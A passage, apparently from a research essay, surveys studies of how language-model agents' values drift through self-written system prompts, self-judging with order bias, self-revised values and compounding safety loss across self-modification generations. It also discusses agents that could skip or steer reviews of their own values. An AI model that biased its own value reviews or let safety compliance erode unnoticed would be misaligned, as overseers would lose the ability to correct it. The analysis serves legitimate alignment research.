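In the studies above, users, ratings or graders pushed the agent in some direction. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, removed most of that pressure and let six models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then saved the draft, discarded it or declared itself finished. After each save, the model left a message for its successor, and the next round began.

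Stroganov set the models three goals, which were to do whatever they liked ("freedom"), to make themselves happier ("happiness"), and to make themselves better in whatever sense they chose ("improvement"). Each model had three runs under each goal, for 54 runs in all. Stroganov limited runs to 20 rounds but lifted the limit for one. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the model chose to stop.

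| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (of 18)** | **15** | **9** | **7** |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the goal, although the goal clearly mattered for Grok 4 and GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 stopped within three rounds in eight of its nine runs and discarded 72% of its drafts, whereas GPT-4o discarded 4% and was still going after 101 rounds. A model that rejects most changes to itself is conservative in Ngo's sense, and accidental changes have few chances to accumulate in it. Opus's short runs are therefore poorly suited to testing for path dependence, even if they are evidence of its caution.

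Stroganov classified the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model, and were already present in the first saved prompt. None of the models adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. By a cruder keyword count, though, 22 of the 54 runs lost at least one of four core themes (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version of the prompt had mentioned.

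Stroganov measured how similar the final prompts were by checking which of 14 themes each one mentioned, then dividing the number two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. If each prompt mentions eight themes, two prompts from the same model share about six, and two from different models share about five.

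The difference is much larger than chance would produce, but it is small if each model returns to its own set of values. The overlap within a model also varied, from 0.77 for GPT-5.1 to 0.28 for Sonnet 4.5, some of whose prompts were extremely short. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from averaging over the three goals, and the rest must come from chance events within the runs. The figures would fit the view that training determines roughly which values a model ends up with, while the events of each run determine the exact ones.

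A further comparison supports the role of training. Stroganov asked each model to describe its values without any rewriting. For all five models that were still available, the final prompts resembled the model's own description more than the other models' descriptions. The margins were small, from 0.03 for Grok 4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o, partly because a typical description already mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 themes, which left little room for them to differ.

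### Accidents within the runs

Some individual runs did seem to depend on an early step. Under the happiness goal, two of Grok 4's three runs kept the name Grok to the end. In the third, the first saved prompt renamed the model Lumen, and the last one described "an AI of serene joy and resilient harmony". All three runs had the same starting prompt and goal, so the first step differed by chance, and later rounds didn't undo it. This is one run, and a name matters much less than a value, but path dependence would produce this pattern.

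In one of its happiness runs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote itself a series of personas and criticised each one when it introduced the next. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener because a tapestry, however beautiful, doesn't grow. It replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because looking after a garden is a burden, and the Resonator with the Prism because constantly adapting to the user was too heavy. Then it went back to the Weaver and replaced it with the Gardener again. It went through this cycle three times in 20 rounds.

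If Gemini really preferred each replacement to the one before it, its preferences were cyclic, like those among honesty, kindness and following rules. Its final values then depended on when Stroganov's limit interrupted the cycle. The run ended at round 20 with the Gardener, and one round fewer would have left the Weaver. A simpler explanation is that Gemini treated each round as a request for something new and invented a reason to change. The cycle would then be a writing habit, but an agent that adopted the resulting instructions would still end up with arbitrary values.

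One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to goal consolidation. It wrote a 269-word prompt, expanded it to 371 words, and then cut it to eight words over four rounds: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Unlike a list of virtues, the first phrase ranks one value above another. Sonnet's other two happiness runs ended with different, longer statements.

Shortening the prompt this far probably made the model depend less on its history. The eight words don't mention helpfulness or uncertainty, so how the model handles both depends on its weights. Shortening notes can also make an accident worse, as when a summary of the pharmacist's case drops the conditions that limited it. The outcome depends on whether the remaining words state something the model would have accepted anyway or a rule it picked up from one unusual case.

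### Order effects in a model's judgment of itself

Stroganov tested whether the saved changes were real improvements, and also recorded an order effect when the model judged its own revisions. For a sample of changes made under the improvement goal, the model answered a test question once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, working under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

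| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total (of 76)** | **18** | **16** | **42** |

More than half of the verdicts changed with the order. A judge that saw no difference between the answers and guessed at random would contradict itself about half the time, so Grok's 12 contradictions out of 20 could easily be guesswork. Random guesses would produce GPT-4o's 20 out of 20 only about once in a million tries, so its verdicts must have followed the position of the answers.

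An agent with this bias that compared its old and new instructions only once would keep or reject a change depending on which it read first, making a temporary order effect permanent. The bias doesn't explain GPT-4o's long run, because in 531 test conversations under the improvement goal, GPT-4o never compared two versions of its prompt on the same question and accepted nearly everything it wrote.

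In GPT-4o's case, there was also little difference in quality for the bias to obscure. An arbitrary choice between equally good answers does no harm by itself, though a long series of such choices could still change the wording in a way that matters. Stroganov found no sign that it had. GPT-4o's prompts changed about 30% of their distinct words every round, and samples taken as late as round 96 still produced answers that the judge couldn't tell apart. But the judge compared only neighbouring versions, so its results can't rule out a large difference between the first and the last.

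GPT-4o's rewriting also shows why the recurrence of honesty and curiosity is limited evidence. Stroganov counted what the prompts said, but a prompt's text and the model's behaviour can each change without the other.

### Agents that revise the values they are given

Stroganov's models all began with an empty prompt. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave agents different starting values and measured how well they performed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, keeping only the code, tools and notes they had saved from earlier sessions. At the start of every session, each agent outside the control groups read a short statement of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. One statement favoured openness to change and told the agent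 to prefer bold transformations to safe adjustments, while the opposite statement favoured conservation. Another favoured self-enhancement, and another favoured concern for others. One control group received no values, and a second received irrelevant text.

In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before every session, so no agent could alter it. Over six coding tasks with ten runs each, the openness agents did better than the agents without values, and the conservation agents did worse. When Liang and colleagues compared the openness and conservation groups directly, an openness run beat a conservation run in roughly four out of five pairings, and in every pairing on one task. The groups also built different kinds of program. Irrelevant text made no detectable difference overall, so the values seem to have mattered.

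These results confirm that a few lines of standing instructions can have a lasting influence, as long as something keeps restoring them. Liang and colleagues also let the agents revise their own values, which is the more interesting case for path dependence. The differences in performance narrowed, with the best group getting worse and the worst group getting better.

If an agent gave priority to its earliest values, the initial differences should have lasted or grown, so the narrowing counts against that. Learning from scores doesn't fully explain the narrowing either, because an agent that wanted higher scores had no reason to abandon the openness values that were earning them. A drift from both sides towards Opus 5's own dispositions would explain why one group declined as the other improved. Alternatively, revising the values may have weakened their influence, for instance by making the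 statements vaguer or longer.

Similar scores also don't imply similar values, since two agents could write quite different statements and perform equally well. Performance is therefore only indirect evidence of where the agents' values ended up. It can't show whether order matters, because the groups differed in their starting values and not in the sequence of their experiences.

### Why history seems to last in some studies and fade in others

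Outside pressure probably explains much of the contrast. Tallam's users rewarded speed, the customer who got an unreasonable refund rewarded generosity, and the feedback in SEABENCH rewarded completed tasks. Stroganov's models had no users and set their own tests. In the feedback model, an agent whose stored verdicts influence it modestly returns to the baseline in its weights when nothing pushes it, but steady rewards for one kind of verdict would keep it away. Liang and colleagues' agents fit this explanation less well, because they had scores to learn from and the best group still declined.

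If this is right, what an agent is rewarded for could matter more than the order in which it faces conflicts. Two copies that did the same work in different orders would receive roughly the same rewards overall, so their values might end up similar. The refund incident is the main evidence against this, because a single reward seems to have established a rule. Acting on such a rule also changes which rewards an agent receives later, so the copies' experiences might soon diverge.

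The studies also looked at different kinds of value. Almost any assistant would profess honesty, clarity and curiosity, and training has presumably reinforced them many times. The behaviour that changed with history involved narrower trade-offs, such as caution against speed or completeness against privacy. Models are more likely to be unsure about these, and Temkit found the largest shifts on the questions where models were least sure. A conflict between values is a trade-off of this kind, so an agent could list honesty and kindness in every version of its instructions and still rank them differently depending on which cases it had met.

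Testing whether that ranking depends on order would require presenting the same conflicts in more than one sequence, and none of these five studies did that. Shao and colleagues gave every agent the harmless task before the dangerous one. Das and colleagues built each sequence one task at a time, starting each task from the state the previous one had left, and didn't rerun the finished sequences in another order. Stroganov's models chose their own tests, so no two runs had the same experiences to reorder. Tallam's restored agent and its control differed in what they had read, and Liang and colleagues' agents differed in the values they started with.

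## Do order effects shrink or grow with more decisions, more copies and more capable models?

The agents with memory ran for at most about 100 rounds, whereas a future agent might settle thousands of conflicts. More decisions by one agent, more copies of it, and a more capable model don't all change order effects in the same way.

### More decisions

Suppose 15% of a model's verdicts would have been different if it had met the same material in another order. That rate is within the range Tennant and colleagues measured. Temkit found that a history of earlier judgments changed a model's usual answer in 15.3% of comparisons, though chance probably explains some of these changes. The figure was 29.3% for code reviews, 10.9% for forum comments and 6.4% for meals.

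If the model makes 1,000 decisions in fresh contexts, about 150 of them flip. The standard deviation of the flipped share is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

so the share stays close to 15%, give or take about one percentage point. Now suppose that the agent stores its first verdict as a rule and applies it to all 1,000 cases. There is a 15% chance that the first verdict was a flipped one, in which case the whole policy flips, and an 85% chance that nothing does. The average is still 150 flipped decisions, but no agent ever ends up with about 150. It has either none or 1,000.

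Most agents would fall between these extremes, because a stored verdict would influence some later decisions without dictating them. The correlation ρ between decisions is 0 if they flip independently and 1 if they all flip together. With n decisions, the variance of the flipped share is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they flipped independently.

| Correlation between flips | Typical variation around 15% | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
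|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 points | 91 |
| 0.066 | 9.2 points | 15 |
| 1 | 35.7 points | 1 |

The correlation of 0.066 is Temkit's estimate for results on the same test item, and it led Temkit to conclude that 8,387 results carried about as much information as 870 independent ones. This shows how little correlation can undo most of the averaging, though 0.066 doesn't measure how closely an agent's decisions are linked.

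A flipped policy is easier to find than 150 scattered flips. If a developer compared 50 of the agent's decisions with verdicts from fresh contexts, almost none or almost all of the decisions would differ. Deleting the rule might also repair most of the damage, unless the agent had already built other records on it. Without the fresh verdicts, though, the flipped policy would look consistent.

Averaging over many decisions also fails when order pushes them all the same way. Tennant and colleagues' estimates imply that a model that recommends acting in 500 of 1,000 evenly balanced cases when the objection comes last would recommend it in 600–620 if the argument for acting came last. Chance would move either total by only about 16. If users tend to raise their doubts last, this shift would appear in every batch of 1,000 decisions.

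Small changes can also compound when each one starts from the result of the last. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that an agent that loses 1% of its safety compliance with each generation of self-modification will have lost about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. Monitoring that checks one generation at a time could easily miss a 1% loss.

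This figure is calculated, not measured, and it assumes that every change goes in the same direction. If each generation raised or lowered compliance by 1% at random, the typical change after 50 generations would be only about 7%. If each generation lost 1% but then recovered a tenth of the total lost ground, the loss would level off at about 8%. Lin and colleagues expect losses in one direction because performance tests reward capability and safety lowers performance. Order effects alone have no consistent direction, so they would compound this way only if something, such as a reward, kept favouring accidental changes in one direction.

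The effect of context on each decision could also grow as the history gets longer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics before and after they debated another model, faced its attempts at persuasion, or read long texts. They measured both the models' stated beliefs and their actions, such as which tool they chose for a task. In persuasion lasting 2 to 10 rounds, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted early, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Temkit's average scores showed no such growth, but they measured only verdicts. Experiments that only ask a model for its opinion might therefore underestimate how much a long history would change its actions.

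### More copies

If 1,000 copies of an agent each stored their own first verdict as a rule, about 150 would store the flipped rule. The flipped share would stay near 15%, as it did for separate decisions, but each copy would follow its own rule every time. Two teachers with the same problem could get opposite advice from different copies, and each would get the same advice if they asked the same copy again.

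If the copies share one memory or instruction file, they inherit the same accident, so there is again a 15% chance that all of them have the flipped rule. Sharing within smaller groups quickly reduces this risk. With ten teams of 100 copies, each team sharing its own file, there is about a 0.14% chance that most teams have the flipped rule, but about an 80% chance that at least one does.

Developers could use this difference by having five copies read the material in different orders, settle a conflict separately and then vote. The chance of a flipped result would then fall from 15% to about 2.7%. This gain depends on keeping the copies separate until they vote, because a copy that read another's verdict first might follow it.

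Developers also have reasons to let copies share knowledge, because one copy can then use what another has learned. Lin and colleagues point out that a compromise can spread between agents that share knowledge, whereas an attacker has to compromise separate agents one by one. An accidental rule could spread the same way. In Hermes, an open-source agent framework that they examined, one component merges skills written by different agents and passes the approved ones to all the agents downstream. It checks a skill's format but not what the skill would do, and it doesn't record where each skill came from. If one agent wrote a skill after an unusual case, the others could receive the skill without the case that explained it.

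Even copies that share no memory are not fully independent, because they have the same weights. Different models also have similar dispositions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and start on the one they chose. They ranked ten types of question by each model's preferences, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79. For work tasks grouped by industry, it was around 0.5 to 0.6.

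Shared dispositions like these come from training rather than the order of events, so a thousand copies would express the same ones whatever they encountered first. Developers could in principle detect these dispositions before release. Shared dispositions would also limit how far copies could diverge, which fits Stroganov's finding that different runs of one model ended with similar but not identical instructions.

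### More capable models

Temkit's experiment gives the most direct comparison of models of different sizes. The table shows how far a history of judgments shifted each model, in standardised units. As explained earlier, the direction of these shifts is in doubt, so their distance from zero is more informative than their sign.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano: −0.34 | GPT-5.2: −0.17 |
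| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: −0.22 | Opus 4.6: −0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: −0.18 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: −0.27 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 4B: +0.19 | Qwen3 30B: +0.10 |

Temkit considers only the OpenAI difference credible evidence that larger models are less affected. But GPT-5.2 is newer as well as larger, so better training could explain the change. The middle Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, scored −0.18, and the whole range from Haiku to Opus is within the margin of error. The Google models seem to show the opposite trend, but Temkit collected much less data on them. Depending on how Temkit handled some duplicated results, the score for Qwen3 30B could be as high as +0.22, which would remove the Qwen difference too.

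Size isn't the only influence on the scores, since Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.32 and the slightly larger Qwen3.5 4B scored −0.08. The scores also average over mostly "yes", mostly "no" and balanced histories, so a model that shifted strongly in opposite directions after different histories could score near zero.

Tennant and colleagues tested only leading models, and none of the four was clearly less sensitive to order than the others. When the two arguments came in separate messages, putting the argument for acting last raised the log-odds of a more favourable judgment by 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.50 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6, each with a standard error of about 0.05. The newer Gemini model shifted at least as much as the older one, but the older one had the highest flip rate of the four, at 22.3%, possibly because more of its flips were random.

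The pattern across models was uneven in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. The table shows how often each model's stated belief or chosen action changed.

| Model | Stated belief after debate | Action after debate | Stated belief after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

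Debate swayed GPT-5 most easily, but Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed most after reading (27.2%). Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B changed their stated beliefs about equally often after a debate, but Claude changed its actions more than twice as often. These changes are not order effects, because the debates and texts supplied new arguments.

The two open models, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, shifted little after reading, which Geng and colleagues attribute to their limited ability to learn from long contexts. If they are right, a model can be stable because it makes poor use of what it has read, and a more capable model might be influenced more by its history. A model that can learn a user's needs from 80,000 words of notes can also pick up an accidental principle from them.

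### Do preferences become more consistent as models improve?

If a model's preferences contained no cycles or other inconsistencies, the order in which it settled its conflicts couldn't lead it to opposite conclusions under List's rule. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that larger models have more consistent preferences. The chance that three of a model's preferences formed a cycle fell sharply with size, to below 1% for the largest models, and a single utility function (a score for each outcome) predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

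Later studies support this only in part. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which of two questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. On work tasks, the trend stopped being significant once they excluded models with a strong bias towards one position. This is probably because the experiment put the options in random order, so a model that always picked the first option would seem to choose at random, and a quarter of its sets of three choices would form cycles. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from more capable models picking by position less often.

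In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each of seven models predicted its held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 93.6%, slightly above DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.4%. If consistency does increase with size, it may level off well before the largest models. The paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so we may learn little from a good fit about what a model would do.

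Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test at the following rates.

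| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model was the most coherent in both conditions, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. The test is strict, because a model fails if its rate of choosing the statement drops from 50% to 48% between two neighbouring versions, even if it rises everywhere else. But this strictness alone can't explain why the largest model did worse than the middle one.

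Consistency across orders is even rarer. In *Do large language models rank moral values*, only four combinations of model and severity level kept their ranking when the order was reversed, three from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek V3.2. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, gave rankings that depended on order at three of the six severity levels.

The rate of under 1% in *Utility Engineering* would also leave many conflicts to settle. Ajayi and colleagues report that the study's pool contained 510 outcomes, which form about 22 million sets of three. If 1% of these sets were cycles, there would be about 220,000 cycles. Many would probably involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, where the final order matters little. But a cycle among important values could lead two copies to different priorities, and we can't tell from the overall rate whether such a cycle exists.

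### What a smaller order effect would mean for an agent's goals

Suppose a new model halves the flip rate, from 15% to 7.5%. The chance that any one stored rule is an accident would also halve, but an accidental rule would still affect just as many later decisions. An agent would also store more than one rule. If it settled 20 basic conflicts separately, the chance that at least one result was an accident would fall only from 96% to 79%, and the expected number of accidents would fall from 3 to 1.5. The flip rate would have to be 1% to bring the chance of any accident down to 18%.

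The average order effect could also shrink without any improvement on the cases where a model is unsure. Suppose one model is unsure about 30% of cases and order flips half of those, so its flip rate is 15%. A better model might be unsure about only 10% of cases, and if order still flips half of them, its flip rate is 5%. The improvement would be real, but the remaining cases would probably include the hardest conflicts between values, and an agent trying to settle its goals would devote most of its effort to those.

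The long-run result also depends on the feedback slope, which determines how quickly the influence of an early verdict fades. A more capable model could have a smaller order effect within a conversation and still have a steeper slope, because it might find relevant notes more reliably and apply their principles more widely. But it might also notice more easily how the teacher's case differs from the pharmacist's, which would make the slope shallower. None of these studies reports how the slope changes with capability.

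## Does deliberate reflection remove order effects?

A model that changes its advice to the teacher because it has just discussed the pharmacist doesn't notice the slip. Nobody has asked it to settle its values, and nothing in the conversation warns it that the order of the cases matters. An agent that set out to revise its own goals would be better placed to catch such a slip. It could know from published research that order misleads both language models and people, and it would have a strong reason to check, since a mistake about its goals would affect everything it did afterwards.

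An agent built on a language model can also open a fresh context, go through the same cases in another order and compare the results. People can't do this, because someone who has judged the pharmacist can't forget that verdict before starting again with the teacher. If 10% of the possible orders would lead the agent to a different conclusion, 22 replays in random orders would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of including at least one of them. The agent could then settle the affected conflicts jointly instead of one at a time.

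Researchers already use this method. When Stroganov had models judge their own revised instructions, each model saw every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed, and a verdict counted only if the model reached it in both orders. But Stroganov, not the models, designed that check, and GPT-4o, left to itself, accepted nearly every change it wrote. If a future agent did apply such checks to its own values, order effects in today's conversations would be poor evidence about its final goals.

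### Choosing how to settle

A replay can reveal an order effect without showing which result is right. For example, the agent that had to rank honesty, kindness and following rules would find that the six possible orders lead to three different rankings, with two orders leading to each. It would learn that its current ranking was an accident of the order, but a vote among the replays would end in a three-way tie.

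The agent then needs a joint method, and different methods give different rankings. Suppose it currently ranks kindness first, following rules second and honesty last. Dropping the weakest preference would move honesty to the top. Making the fewest changes allows three rankings, including the current one, so the agent could choose that method and break the tie by keeping its current ranking. A copy that currently ranks honesty first could keep its own ranking by choosing to drop the weakest preference. Both agents would have found the order effect and adopted a reasonable joint method, yet their rankings would still differ because they first met the conflicts in different orders. As in chaotic reflection, each agent's way of revising its values would confirm the values it held before the revision.

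Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows why an agent might favour whichever inquiry suits its present values. In his example, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is right and a 50% chance that killing people is right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right. It has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake".

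- If it asks, it will become certain that cakes are right and bake one, which is worth 1 × 1 = 1.
- If it doesn't ask, it will stay uncertain and cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The agent therefore doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would ask. An agent could reason the same way about reviewing its early verdicts. If it expected the review to demote a goal it can easily achieve, it would have a reason to skip the review.

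Armstrong's remedy begins with a condition on the agent's probabilities. For every set of values u and every action a that the agent could take,

E[P(u is right | a)] = P(u is right).

The agent's probability now must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Asking the programmer can still move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the agent thinks both answers are equally likely. The agent that already knows the programmer will say "cake" breaks this condition, because it expects its probability to rise to 1 but hasn't raised it yet.

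This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which will be easier. It will choose the easy option, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source then tells it that the right option is the hard one, the expected value falls to 1. The agent would rather not hear this, although its probabilities for cakes and deaths would stay at 50% each. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as the fact that cakes are easy.

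An agent that met the full condition would gain nothing by steering its own review, but sequential settling could still make the review useless. If the agent treats an early verdict as fixed, it in effect gives that verdict a probability of 1, which Bayesian updating can never lower. The equation still holds, because the agent also expects a probability of 1 after any review, but the review can't correct the accident.

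Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. It pursues one set of values until a change that its designers have approved, then pursues the next set, and it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. Such an agent wouldn't resist if its developers replayed its early cases in another order, but it would have no motive to start a replay itself.

An agent that knows about order effects could even use them when reviewing its own values, by putting cases in the order that leads to the conclusions it wants. Armstrong points out that an agent that learns its values from people's answers could similarly choose its questions to get the answers it wants, for example by exploiting pairs of moral dilemmas that are similar in form but provoke different reactions.

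An agent can also bias its reflection without planning to. Suppose its first verdict on a conflict is as good as a coin toss, and it replays the verdict only if it dislikes the result. It will end up with the verdict it likes 75% of the time if it allows itself one replay, and about 94% of the time if it allows three. *Value Leakage* (2026) found something similar in models answering estimation questions where a number on one side of a threshold was "bad" by the model's own values. Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. Longer reasoning also went with less bias in eight of nine questions for Claude Opus 4.7, but the paper suggests that an unwelcome first estimate led to both, so this may not mean that reflection helps.

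### Philosophers and the trolley problem

If reflection protects people against order effects, it should protect professional philosophers, who think about moral dilemmas for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which philosophers and two comparison groups saw pairs of dilemmas. One pair consisted of two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path.

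People who judge Switch first usually accept it and then condemn Push. People who judge Push first condemn it and are then more likely to condemn Switch too. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine gives a reason to treat Push and Switch differently. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas favoured the same answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among respondents with a PhD in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62%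 and 29%.

This resembles the pharmacist's case turning into a general principle. The philosophers had seen every case by the time they answered, and most would already have known the doctrine. Schwitzgebel concludes that they used their skill less to apply principles consistently than to choose principles that justified verdicts they had reached for other reasons.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of them to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These people spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Some participants saw a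 new case, Drop, in place of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

| Share who rated the two cases as morally equal | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

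The instruction to reflect changed people's judgments, with 39% of those who received it rating the two cases as equal, against 54% of the rest. But it did not reduce the order effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Order affected the ethics specialists most, though chance could explain the difference between them and the other philosophers.

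The 2015 study didn't reproduce the effect of order on principles. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect 59% of the time when Switch came first and 62% of the time when it came second. The study differed from the first in several ways, and only 66 philosophers both saw the original setup and didn't know about the earlier research, which is too few for a fair comparison. Order reliably changes people's verdicts on trolley cases, but the evidence that it changes their principles is mixed.

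The choice of cases did affect responses to one principle. Of the philosophers who had judged Push, 22% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 32% of those who had judged Drop. Replaying the same cases in a different order wouldn't detect this kind of influence. To detect it, the agent would have to suspect that the cases it had met were unrepresentative.

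These experiments are strong evidence that thinking harder about a case isn't enough to remove an order effect. They are weaker evidence about an agent that replays its reasoning, because participants couldn't judge the cases afresh and the instructions didn't mention that order could mislead them. When a reader asked whether warning philosophers about the effect would help, Schwitzgebel replied that he didn't know. A warning might reduce the effect, or it might strengthen it by making people more eager to stay consistent with their first answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how people encounter their choices, or giving them feedback, may work better than asking them to reflect. An agent that judged its cases in several fresh contexts would be changing how it encounters them.

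### Courts and precedent

Judges deliberate carefully, publish their reasons and can consult centuries of earlier decisions. Common-law systems still give early cases extra weight through *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts follow earlier rulings, so that people can predict the law. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) points out that this could amplify an arbitrary influence on the first decision. It describes five studies in which 1,023 participants, mostly laypeople, decided pairs of legal cases in different orders.

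In one study, participants considered a patient who wanted to end his life in a hospital so that surgeons could give his organs to two dying people. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. Participants granted the multiple sclerosis request 62% of the time when they saw it first, and 39% when they had just decided the depression case. They granted the depression request 21% of the time when it came first and 9% when it came second.

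A second study adapted an English case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice. In the other, the crew draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. Participants convicted the apprentice's killers 71% of the time when that case came first and 82% of the time when it followed the lottery. The difference in verdicts was borderline significant, but ratings of how reasonable the killers' defence was fell more clearly, from 51.5 to 36.2 out of 100. Here the second judgment moved away from the first, probably because the secret killing looked worse beside a fair lottery. An early case can therefore shift the judgment of a later one in either direction, and an agent that looked only for excessive consistency could miss the effect.

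Participants didn't seem to notice the influence reliably. Afterwards, 61% said the first case hadn't affected their second decision. Some were surely right, since order changes only a minority of verdicts, but nobody could tell by introspection whether they would have decided differently with the cases reversed. An agent's impression that order hadn't swayed it would be similarly weak evidence.

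In the real 1884 case, the judges ruled that necessity is no defence to murder. When participants saw the lottery case first, only 37% convicted. If a killing by consent had reached the courts first, and the judges had shared these participants' view, English law might have begun with a narrow defence that did not cover the cabin boy's killing. This is speculative, because professional judges may think differently from laypeople, but it shows how one early case could determine which principle later courts have to work around.

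Courts can also overrule their earlier decisions. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it for public schools in 1954, so a system that gives priority to the past can still correct a serious mistake. But the correction took 58 years, and it depended on people harmed by the rule challenging it in court. When an agent settles its values privately, nobody challenges how it resolved early conflicts between them. Developers could provide that challenge by making the agent re-argue old conflicts from the losing side, as long as the agent accepts the outcome.

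### Does reasoning help language models?

Tennant and colleagues ran their experiment with the models' reasoning switched on. GPT-5.4 Pro used medium reasoning effort, and the Claude and Gemini models adjusted their own reasoning length. Reasoning didn't remove the order effects they found. It may have reduced them, but they didn't test the models with reasoning off for comparison. They also didn't warn the models about order or let them replay the dilemma.

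Reasoning seems to help more when a question has a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions and varied the position of the correct option from A to D. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. The second column shows the gap when the prompt told the model to think step by step.

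| Model | Answering directly | Thinking step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
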